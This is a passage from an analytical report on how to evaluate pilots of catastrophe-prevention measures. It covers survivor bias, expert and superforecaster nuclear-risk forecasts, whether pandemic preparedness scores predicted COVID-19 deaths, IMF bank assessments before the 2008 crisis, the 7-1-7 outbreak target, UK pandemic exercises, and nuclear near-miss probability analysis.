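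They gave an example in which a giant eruption has a 50 per cent chance of occurring in each period, and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. In periods that life survives, an eruption has occurred only

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

of the time. The true chance is 5.5 times as high as the frequency that survivors would tend to find.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but not the conclusion. Life rarely lasts long on a planet with frequent deadly eruptions, so our survival is evidence that they are infrequent. He argues that this evidence cancels the selection effect, so people can treat the observed frequency as roughly the true one.

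Suppose, for example, that life has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and that the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among planets where life survived, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the high rate, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But life survives 11 periods only 0.14 per cent of the time at the high rate, against 39 per cent at the low one, so survival favours the low rate by about 281 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the low rate by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. An observer who had watched the Earth without being at risk from the eruptions would get the same answer.

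Thomas assumes that people should start from the ordinary chance of an eruption, without first adjusting for how many observers would exist in each case. He expects this to be controversial, and philosophers may still resist it. His argument seems right to people who use evidence methodically in everyday cases, where nobody discounts a long run of tails because a head would have been fatal.

The dispute matters less for pilots than for asteroids, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth or even a quarter of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it. A greater danger is the more ordinary bias of studying only survivors. Thomas contrasts a researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack with one who picks people when they are young and finds that they all reach 100. Only the second has learned much about the diet, because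 the first could only have picked people who were still alive. Evaluators should therefore list the pilot countries before the trial and keep all of them in the analysis, including any whose government collapses and stops sending data.

### What judgement can add

Years without a catastrophe barely change what people believe about the risk, so their final judgement depends mostly on what they believed before the pilot. Researchers can at least collect those earlier beliefs systematically. One way is a conditional forecast, in which people estimate the chance of a catastrophe as things stand and then the chance if governments adopt a particular policy.

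Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, did this for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. They recruited 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The question was whether nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. These were the median answers:

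| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Reduction from a crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Reduction from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Reduction from all six policies together | 50% | 42% |

The network would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states over lines that could survive physical damage and cyberattacks. In a failsafe review, each state would look for ways it might use a nuclear weapon by accident. The forecasts thus concern adoption by every relevant country, and a pilot in a few of them cannot show what effect that would have. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of a later article on the survey, adds that participants thought much-debated ideas such as a no-first-use policy were less important.

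The two groups nearly agreed on the proportion by which the six policies would reduce the risk, but their estimates imply very different absolute reductions. Halving a 5 per cent risk removes 2.5 percentage points, while cutting a 1 per cent risk by 42 per cent removes about 0.4. This comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but a sixfold difference would matter to a treasury deciding how much to spend. Very few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts in the survey would begin.

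A conditional forecast may also combine a policy's effect with what its adoption reveals about the world. If nuclear powers agreed on a crisis network, relations between them would probably have improved already, so a sensible forecaster would lower their estimate of the risk of war even if the network were useless. Governments want to know P(y | do(x)), the risk if somebody introduces the policy, but forecasters may be giving P(y | x), the risk given that the policy has been adopted. Organisers can reduce the confusion by asking forecasters to imagine that states adopted the policy for a reason unrelated to the risk.

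Past accuracy doesn't yet show whether to believe experts or superforecasters about catastrophic risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports that experts put the chance of human extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55 per cent, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that now have answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They gave AI systems a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent, but AI systems achieved one in July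 2025.

As a group, people who did well on these questions held no consistent view about the long-term risks, so their scores can't settle the disagreement. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting no change will usually score well on such questions.

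The forecasts of catastrophe itself are much harder to score. If 2045 arrives without a nuclear catastrophe, the superforecasters' 1 per cent forecast will have done better than the experts' 5 per cent by a factor of only 1.04 (0.99/0.95). Earlier surveys had the same problem. Williams and colleagues recount that 79 security specialists in 2005 gave a median 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but their forecast had implied an 80 per cent chance of that outcome.

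Forecasts about a policy's effects are even harder to check, because we can see what happens with the policy or without it, but not both. The median expert thought there was only a 15 per cent chance that governments would set up the network, and if they never do, nobody can check the predictions about what would follow from it. If they do set it up, nobody will see what would have happened without it.

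Forecasts are more useful for deciding what a pilot should measure. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees for AI risk, which link the distant outcome to questions about nearer events and estimate how useful each answer would be. Organisers of a pilot could put similar questions to a panel before the trial. Suppose an expert puts the risk of some catastrophe at 4 per cent, and would lower this to 3 per cent if most firms obeyed a new safety rule and raise it to 4.5 per cent if they did not. To be consistent, she must see a one in three chance of most firms obeying, because 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 4.5 = 4. Auditors can check within two years whether most firms obey. If she would stay at 4 per cent either way, the organisers should ask what result would change her mind, and try to measure that instead.

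## Do preparedness scores predict how countries fare in a real emergency?

Catastrophes rarely happen during a pilot, so evaluators often report a surrogate outcome such as a preparedness score. Real crises have tested national assessments of this kind at least twice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, assessors reported favourably on two countries whose banks then collapsed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer deaths according to one set of estimates, but not according to two others.

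### When the surrogate improves and more people die

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes how this led doctors to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received either encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo.

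The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but after an average of ten months, the patients taking them had 2.5 times the risk of dying (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped the drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of another drug also ended early because of extra deaths.

A smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, shows how easily a surrogate can hide such harm. After six weeks, researchers found severe rhythm problems in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still examine, and in 13 of the 34 on placebo. But *Outcome based subgroup analysis* notes that 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died by then, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo.

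The effect of any measure on the outcome of interest has two parts:

total effect = (change in surrogate × effect of surrogate on outcome) + effect by other routes

A surrogate is sound only if the measure affects the real outcome almost entirely through the surrogate, so that the last term is close to zero. In CAST, the drugs also caused fatal rhythms. If suppressing extra beats prevented 10 deaths per 1,000 patients but the drugs' other effects caused 30, the drugs would cause a net 20 deaths per 1,000, while someone who counted only extra beats would report 10 lives saved.

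Extra heartbeats predicted death well, but they were a bad guide to whether the drugs helped patients. A preparedness score could fail in the same way. Suppose a health ministry takes its best outbreak investigators off their normal work to write plans for outside assessors. The country's score may rise while its response gets worse. So even if high-scoring countries do better in emergencies, raising a country's score might not improve its response.

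### How the two main pandemic scores work

WHO launched the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) after the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government volunteers and assesses itself, and outside experts then check the results. The evaluation covers 19 areas in which the International Health Regulations require countries to have capacity, such as laboratories and disease surveillance. More than 100 countries have completed one. WHO intended it to identify gaps that a national plan could fill, not to rank countries, but a project called Prevent Epidemics averages a country's scores in the 19 areas into a single "ReadyScore" out of 100.

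The Global Health Security (GHS) Index ranks countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. For the October 2019 edition, researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They combined the answers into an overall score out of 100 and six category scores: prevention, detection, response, health system, compliance with international norms, and risk environment, which includes political stability, infrastructure and how well the government works.

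Within months, COVID-19 had made the ranking look odd. The United States had come first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices*. Singapore had scored 58.7 and New Zealand 54.0, both behind Brazil.

### What researchers found after COVID-19

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) tested both scores on the first six months of the pandemic. The scores were closely correlated (0.82), but neither was much use for prediction. Among the 26 countries that had detected a case imported from China by 20 February 2020, those with more air travel from affected Chinese cities detected one sooner, and the scores added very little to what air travel predicted.

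By July, countries with higher preparedness scores had reported more deaths per million people. This link disappeared once Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, especially age. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similarly negative conclusion about the mostly rich members of the OECD.

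In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021. They split the death toll into two measures: how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. After adjusting for factors largely outside a government's control, such as altitude, season and the age of the population, they tested 28 indicators that policy might influence. Neither the JEE, the GHS Index nor any of their components was meaningfully linked to either measure. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores but did well on both measures.

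Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government or said that most people can be trusted, though infected people there were just as likely to die. Bollyky and colleagues calculated that, if the link is causal, infections worldwide would have been 13 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 per cent lower if every country had at least its level of trust in other people. They stress that their study cannot show causes. Low trust in other people often goes with inequality and corruption, either of which could have made the pandemic worse in other ways.

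Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, obtained a result more favourable to the index by measuring deaths differently. A country that rarely tests will report few COVID-19 deaths however many people die. They therefore used excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the period, and adjusted for age:

ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if each age group had died at the American COVID-19 rate

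To see why age matters, suppose the American rate is 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 20 per 1,000 older people. At those rates, a country of 10 million with 2 million older people would have 48,000 deaths, while one with only 300,000 older people would have 15,700. If each country actually has 24,000 excess deaths, they have the same number per head, but the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.5 in the older country and about 1.5 in the younger one.

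Across 183 countries, GHS scores had a slightly positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11), but the correlation became negative (−0.39) once Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age. When they also adjusted for income, each additional five points on the GHS score was associated with a 0.21 lower age-adjusted ratio for excess deaths. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79.

These figures use excess-death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from WHO or The Economist instead, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. Only higher scores in the risk environment category were still associated with fewer deaths.

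Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and many in Asia lack reliable death records, so all three organisations filled the gaps with statistical models. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths, which poor countries undercount. They may be right, but a model that predicts missing deaths from features that poorly prepared countries share could create some of the link that the researchers then find.

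The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because several of its authors work at NTI, which helps produce the index. According to the GHS Index website, the "vast majority" of well-prepared countries had lower death rates than less prepared ones. This claim is too strong, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries.

### Why the answers differ

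Two of the corrections matter even when researchers make them one at a time. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after their first reported case. A 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with 3 per cent more reported deaths. After correction for unreported deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after a further adjustment for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Only the last figure is even borderline significant, but the direction of the change makes sense, because well-prepared countries tend to count their dead properly and to have more old people, and both make them look worse in a simple comparison.

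Whether preparedness scores appear to predict outcomes also depends on when the comparison is made. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt 2022) compared GHS scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55.

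Wealth may explain much of the favourable result. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem of missing data by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher GHS scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer significant in most years.

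Advanced economies averaged 58 points and emerging ones 47, so the overall score partly reflects wealth. It may also reflect other things, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups of countries. Higher scores for early detection and the risk environment still predicted lower mortality in 2021 after Jang and colleagues adjusted for the type of economy. However, few of the 59 countries were poor, and donors spend most of their preparedness money in poor countries.

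Geography also helped some countries with modest scores. In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that islands had 65 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020–21, compared with 194 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, although this association weakened after adjustment for corruption.

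Strategy also mattered. Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan explicitly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus, and on average they had no excess deaths. This is a small sample, and three of the five are small or medium-sized islands. Even so, New Zealand's choice to close its border and eliminate the virus probably protected it more than anything assessors scored in 2019.

In the United States, by contrast, much of the capacity went unused. The country had the highest GHS score in the world, but Ledesma and colleagues ranked it only 41st among 57 high-income countries on their age-adjusted ratio. They blame states that pursued different strategies, rules that delayed diagnostic tests, and confusing public messages. The index mostly measured what the country had, such as laboratories and plans, and assessors could hardly have predicted in 2019 how officials in Washington would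 use them.

All of these studies concern a single pandemic. Bollyky and colleagues accept that laboratories and other capacities that made no visible difference to COVID-19 may matter a great deal for another disease. Some older evidence supports the index. The Public Health Communication Centre in New Zealand reports that, before COVID-19, the share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for each additional 10 points on the index. But people in rich countries die less often from such diseases, so this too may partly reflect wealth.

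### Favourable reports on banks that were about to fail

In 1999 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank began the Financial Sector Assessment Program as a voluntary pilot in a dozen countries, including Ireland. Teams of specialists visited each country, compared its regulations with international standards, and ran stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a shock such as a recession. The findings were more detailed than a single preparedness score but served a similar purpose, which was to assess whether a country was ready for a banking crisis before one happened.

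The programme initially got good reviews. In January 2006 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published Goldsbrough, Kaufman and colleagues' *Report on the Evaluation of the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2006). The office called the programme a "distinct improvement" in the IMF's ability to monitor financial sectors, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Evaluation of IMF finance assessments* (2006).

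That August the IMF published an updated assessment of Ireland with a positive outlook. It described the banks as profitable and well capitalised, and reported that the largest had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks, though it did mention rapid lending and high house prices. Two years later the banks were failing, and the government guaranteed their debts. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Role in Ireland* concludes that the IMF did not foresee the full nature or extent of the country's vulnerabilities. In a later chapter, the Office describes imbalances that grew gradually but persistently between 2000 and 2008.

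The timing was even worse in Iceland. An update dated August 2008 found that the banks met the minimum requirements and that stress tests suggested they were resilient, though it warned about their dependence on foreign funding. All three large banks collapsed that October. *Iceland in Crisis D* (Zeissler, Ikeda and Metrick, 2014) notes that Irish and Icelandic banks had grown at a similar speed before they failed almost simultaneously.

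The IMF's later review of its loan to *Iceland* helps explain the mistake. Inflated asset prices and opaque lending between banks and holding companies had hidden how poor many of the banks' loans were. Assessors could calculate a capital ratio correctly from the published accounts and still get a reassuring figure for a bank in serious trouble. A stress test based on the same accounts would have the same flaw.

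An internal evaluation of the programme's first ten years was much harsher than the one in 2006. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IFI financial sector assessments of limited use* (2009), it found that assessors had overlooked some firms important enough to threaten the whole financial system, missed links across borders, and relied too heavily on markets to discipline banks. The United States had not been assessed before the crisis began there.

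People remember Ireland and Iceland because their assessments went wrong, so we cannot judge from these two cases how often a favourable report was justified. The pilot had shown that outside teams could assess a country's financial system and that some governments would let them, but only a crisis could test whether a good assessment meant the banks were safe. In 2010, after the crisis, the IMF made regular stability assessments compulsory for 25 places with large or highly connected financial sectors. This addressed the problem of countries refusing to take part, but not the problem of misleading accounts.

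### What a pilot with a higher score has shown

The questions behind the pandemic scores have changed since COVID-19. GHS Index (2022) reviews whether the 2019 edition contained the right information, and points to political, social and governance factors. The 2021 edition has 37 indicators instead of 34, and the top score, that of the United States, fell from 83.5 to 75.9. Because the questions changed, this drop is not evidence that American preparedness declined. To measure its progress, a pilot country needs to use one edition throughout or rescore its starting position with the new questions.

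WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025) reports that 195 governments submitted self-assessments that year and that WHO supported 20 JEEs. WHO now also publishes a Dynamic Preparedness Metric, which covers risk and preparedness in 196 countries and which it updates quarterly. Alongside these scores, it increasingly relies on exercises, reviews of real outbreaks, targets for response times, and discussion between governments in the Universal Health and Preparedness Review. These seem sensible responses to the American experience, but no emergency on the scale of COVID-19 has tested them yet.

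Some of these measurements now also affect funding, because the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, uses a WHO metric of risk and need to guide its grants. Governments that supply some of the underlying data might exaggerate their weaknesses before a grant and their progress after it. Independent assessors would reduce this problem, although Ireland and Iceland had them too.

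Suppose a pilot country with the average age-adjusted ratio of 1.79 raises its GHS score by 10 points. If the link that Ledesma and colleagues found with IHME's data is causal, the ratio would fall by 0.42 to 1.37, which means 23 per cent fewer deaths in a pandemic like COVID-19. With the estimates from WHO or The Economist, the same increase would prevent no deaths. Governments should not use either number to argue for adoption, because both come from comparing different countries at one time. Researchers would learn more by comparing countries whose scores rose between two similar pandemics with countries whose scores stayed the same, but that would require a second pandemic like COVID-19.

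A higher score is evidence for one of the five claims a pilot might support, namely that the measure changed something measurable. Whether the measure also lowered risk depends on how the country gained its points. Because the GHS Index uses only public information, a government could raise its score by publishing a plan it already had. Another government might train 200 outbreak investigators and gain fewer points, or none if it never published the details. Organisers should report which indicators rose and what the government did to raise them, so that others can judge whether the same steps would save lives in their own countries.

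## What can exercises, near misses and smaller emergencies show?

Small outbreaks, emergency exercises and near misses happen often enough for evaluators to count them during a pilot. They also show how officials act, whereas a preparedness score mostly records what a country has in place. But each resembles a catastrophe in only some respects, and a country could improve on all three and still be badly exposed to a larger emergency.

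### Speed in small outbreaks

In 2021 a group of public health specialists proposed the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect every suspected outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within 1 day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within 7 days of notification. These actions include sending an investigation team, confirming the cause in a laboratory, controlling infection in clinics and informing the public. For a disease that is not normally present, the date of emergence is the day the first known patient fell ill, which investigators usually have to work out afterwards.

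Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, tried the target on 41 real events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The table gives the number of events that met each part:

| Type of event | Events | Detected in 7 days | Notified in 1 day | Response complete in 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
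| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Diseases spread by insects and ticks | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Other | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 41 | 22 (54%) | 29 (71%) | 20 (49%) | 11 (27%) |

Officials began at least one response action within a day of notification in 80 per cent of events, but they completed all seven actions on time in fewer than half. Responses to measles, polio and yellow fever were the slowest, taking a median of 31 days to complete.

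The trial showed that governments can measure their speed in this way. It is weaker evidence of how fast the five countries usually are, because each government chose events that it thought typical and had good records for, and officials assessed their own performance. Even if the 41 events had been a random sample, the true share meeting the whole target could have been anywhere between about 16 and 42 per cent. Three of the researchers, Bochner, Lee and McClelland, had also helped to propose the target.

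The review was more useful for finding out why detection and response were slow. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and for response it was a lack of money or other resources that officials could use at once. Some of these problems are fairly cheap to fix. In Nigeria, the median time to respond fell from 6 days to 2 after the government set up a fund for investigating outbreaks. Of the 291 factors that helped or hindered officials, 40 did not match any indicator in WHO's Joint External Evaluation (JEE). These included conflict, poor mobile coverage and low trust in the health system.

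Several governments have since adopted the target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand, reports that the country piloted it in 2024 and extended it nationwide in 2025. Between January 2024 and June 2025, 50 per cent of 1,435 events met all three parts of the target. Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria, while the five trial countries picked a few serious ones, so its success rate, nearly twice theirs, does not show that it is nearly twice as fast. Because Thailand counted many more events, a change in its speed would soon show up in the figures. Researchers have also studied the target's use in Liberia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*) and Cambodia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*).

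Advocates of 7-1-7 often cite Uganda. According to Global Health NOW (2026), health authorities there used the target to find weaknesses that earlier Ebola outbreaks had exposed, and in 2025 they detected a new outbreak in 10 days and began to respond in one day. That is impressive for Ebola, but it misses the seven-day target for detection.

### Does speed in small outbreaks predict speed in a pandemic?

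Nobody has yet shown that countries that meet the target have fewer deaths, even in small outbreaks. Bochner and colleagues listed this as a subject for later research. Meeting the target very likely does reduce deaths to some extent. In *7-1-7*, a comment on the trial, Mayigane, Vedrasco and Chungong (2023), who are WHO staff, argue that any delay directly affects the outcome. For example, if cases double every five days, an outbreak will be about 2.6 times as large when the response starts a week late.

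A pandemic also strains parts of the system that small outbreaks do not. Suppose a country has ten response teams, and each outbreak occupies one team for three weeks. With two outbreaks a month, a team is always free and every response can start immediately. If a new virus appears in 60 districts in the same week, ten districts get a team right away and the last ten wait 15 weeks. Nobody could have predicted that delay from the country's perfect record in small outbreaks alone. Similarly, officials in the trial countries named competing priorities, including COVID-19, among the reasons for slow responses to other diseases.

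The target also leaves out developing vaccines and treatments and distributing them en masse, as Bochner and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the 41 events involved diseases that doctors already knew how to recognise, yet two of the six outbreaks of COVID-19 or influenza took longer than a week to detect.

A slow response can also teach a government more than a fast one. In 2015, South Korea was slow to contain MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease, and had 186 cases, the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. Afterwards it built spare hospital capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) credits these preparations with helping South Korea to find and isolate COVID-19 cases rapidly in early 2020. The changes it made after MERS were a much better guide to how it would handle COVID-19 than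 its slow response in 2015.

### What British exercises found, and what officials did about it

In February 2016, four years before COVID-19, British officials held Exercise Alice, which began with three imaginary MERS patients in England and grew to 50 cases with about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined around 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak, and debated whether to isolate people in hotels or ask them to stay at home. The exercise ended with a list of 12 actions, including writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

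The Department of Health did not assign the actions to anyone. Officials completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the quarantine planning. In September 2020 the department admitted that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, was much larger than Alice. It lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, the devolved nations, eight local resilience forums (groups of local public services) and six prisons. The scenario was the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The exercise report listed 22 detailed lessons, and its main conclusion was that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands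 of a severe pandemic". For instance, hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed a great deal of extra support. A Welsh exercise in 2014 had already found that the most serious problem was the limited capacity of adult social care.

Ministers discussed pandemic influenza at a committee meeting in February 2017 and agreed that officials should consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, but the Inquiry found no reference at the meeting to the main conclusion of Cygnus. The government also set up a board to improve readiness. Planning for a no-deal Brexit later took priority over carrying out the recommendations, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Peters reports in *Lloyd*, an article in a local government magazine, that the Inquiry also heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government.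 But the work did produce a draft influenza bill, which officials drew on when they wrote the emergency Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

The Inquiry also criticised Cygnus for covering only influenza and a single scenario. Starting in the seventh week made this worse, because participants could not practise keeping the virus out or stopping its early spread, the measures that worked in several Asian countries. Although Alice was a smaller exercise about a less prominent threat, its participants raised the questions that mattered in 2020.

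The Inquiry's timeline lists 13 major exercises in the UK between 2003 and 2018, which revealed many of the same problems. Repeatedly finding the same fault is good evidence that it exists and that nobody has fixed it. A successful exercise is weaker evidence of preparedness, because participants know the emergency is imaginary and the organisers choose which problems to include.

### Pegasus and WHO's exercises

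The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. Each exercise should cover every stage from the first outbreak to several waves (Scottish Government, 2026). Governments should publish their findings within three months and an action plan within six (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

The UK government held Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. Dalton (2025), a health minister, called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history, with every government department taking part over three core days. Before it began, 17 local resilience forums had tried a smaller tabletop exercise, and The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that they complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources. Pegasus again used a single disease, though the government said in the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness*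 (2025) that the lessons would apply to other diseases.

It is too early to judge whether the follow-up will be better this time. In January 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that a further phase on recovery would take place in the summer and that the full report would come out in the winter, over a year after the core days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). More encouragingly, early findings have already gone into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. However, the strategy is about building capabilities by 2030 and, as the government notes, does not set out how ministers would respond to a pandemic.

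In April 2025, WHO ran Exercise Polaris, a two-day simulation in which more than 15 countries responded to a fictional virus spreading around the world. It tested a new way of coordinating emergency staff across borders. A national pilot can't test this kind of cooperation. But governments may share staff and vaccines less readily in a real emergency than in a simulation, and the exercise could not measure that.

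Most published evaluations of health emergency exercises look at what participants learned or how confident they felt afterwards. Far fewer examine how participants perform in a real emergency, and in those that do, it is hard to separate the effect of exercises from that of good management, because better-run organisations may hold more exercises. A government with 60 districts could test the effect by drawing lots to choose 30 that hold an exercise this year, while the others wait until next year. It could then use the 7-1-7 definitions to compare how quickly the two groups respond to small outbreaks in the meantime. This would show whether exercises change what people do in a real outbreak, though only a small one.

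### Turning a near miss into a probability

In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, opened nine times and then stuck open. Operators brought the reactor under control. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, then set up a programme to look for events that could have led to core damage. In 1978, before the accident, a review group had recommended analysing such precursors.

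The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. Plant operators must report certain failures, and analysts discard about 85 per cent of the reports at a first screening. They study the rest with a computer model of the plant that includes the usual failure rates of its equipment and staff. The analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing in the model, because it could have failed too. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that an event like this one would have damaged the core.

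If safety equipment was out of order but nothing set off an accident, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The same method could work for a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus. Suppose that three barriers stand between a spill and an epidemic, with these invented chances of failure:

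| Barrier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The sealed room keeps the virus in | 1 in 50 |
| Staff isolate an infected worker in time | 1 in 10 |
| Health officials trace contacts and stop the outbreak | 1 in 5 |

If the barriers fail independently, the chance that a spill causes an epidemic is

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500. Now suppose that the virus escapes from the room and infects a worker, but staff isolate the worker in time. The first barrier has failed and the others keep their ordinary chances of failing, so the conditional probability is

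1/10 × 1/5 = 0.02

or 1 in 50. The escape is as serious as 50 ordinary spills, although nobody outside the laboratory fell ill in either case.

A missing barrier also adds risk when nothing spills. If the laboratory averages two spills a year and the isolation unit closes for three months, the expected number of spills in that time is 0.5. The chance of an epidemic over the three months would be about 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.0002 with the unit open, and 0.5 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 0.002 with it closed. The closure therefore adds 0.0018, or about 1 in 560, to the chance of an epidemic.

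Evaluators in a pilot could add up these probabilities each year. The total would be better evidence of lower risk in the pilot country than a count of incidents, provided that the model includes the right barriers and their failure rates are roughly correct. The NRC can base its failure rates on decades of data about pumps and generators, but for pandemics or AI systems, many of the rates would be expert guesses.

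### What can go wrong with near misses

The calculation above is valid only if barriers fail independently, but their failures often share a cause. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, either of two circuit breakers should have been able to shut down the reactor automatically. Both failed because of the same fault, a sticking latch, and both failed again three days later. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin in 1975, small beads of resin blocked the strainers on all three emergency feedwater pumps. In the laboratory example, isolation and contact tracing might both rely on the same overloaded testing service. If tracing fails 80 per cent of the time when isolation has failed, the probability that both fail after an escape is 1/10 × 4/5, or 8 per cent, four times the earlier figure.

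Unreported incidents can reverse the apparent result of a pilot. Suppose a country has ten dangerous incidents a year, and only three are reported to the national office. A new reporting law halves the number of incidents to five but raises the share reported to 80 per cent, so the number of reports rises from three to four. To detect the improvement, evaluators need audits or another independent way of finding incidents. Even the NRC would miss some incidents if it relied on reports alone. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, one of which came from an inspection finding for which the plant had issued no event report.

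Serious near misses are rare. Hunter counts 74 precursors at American plants between 2015 and 2024, and just two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A few pilot countries might see no near miss that serious in five years, so evaluators would again face the problem of rare events. Evaluators could also mistake luck for progress. If five countries record ten ordinary spills and one escape in a year, the escape accounts for over 80 per cent of the total probability. If the next year had as many spills but no escape, the total would fall by that much even if the laboratories were no safer.

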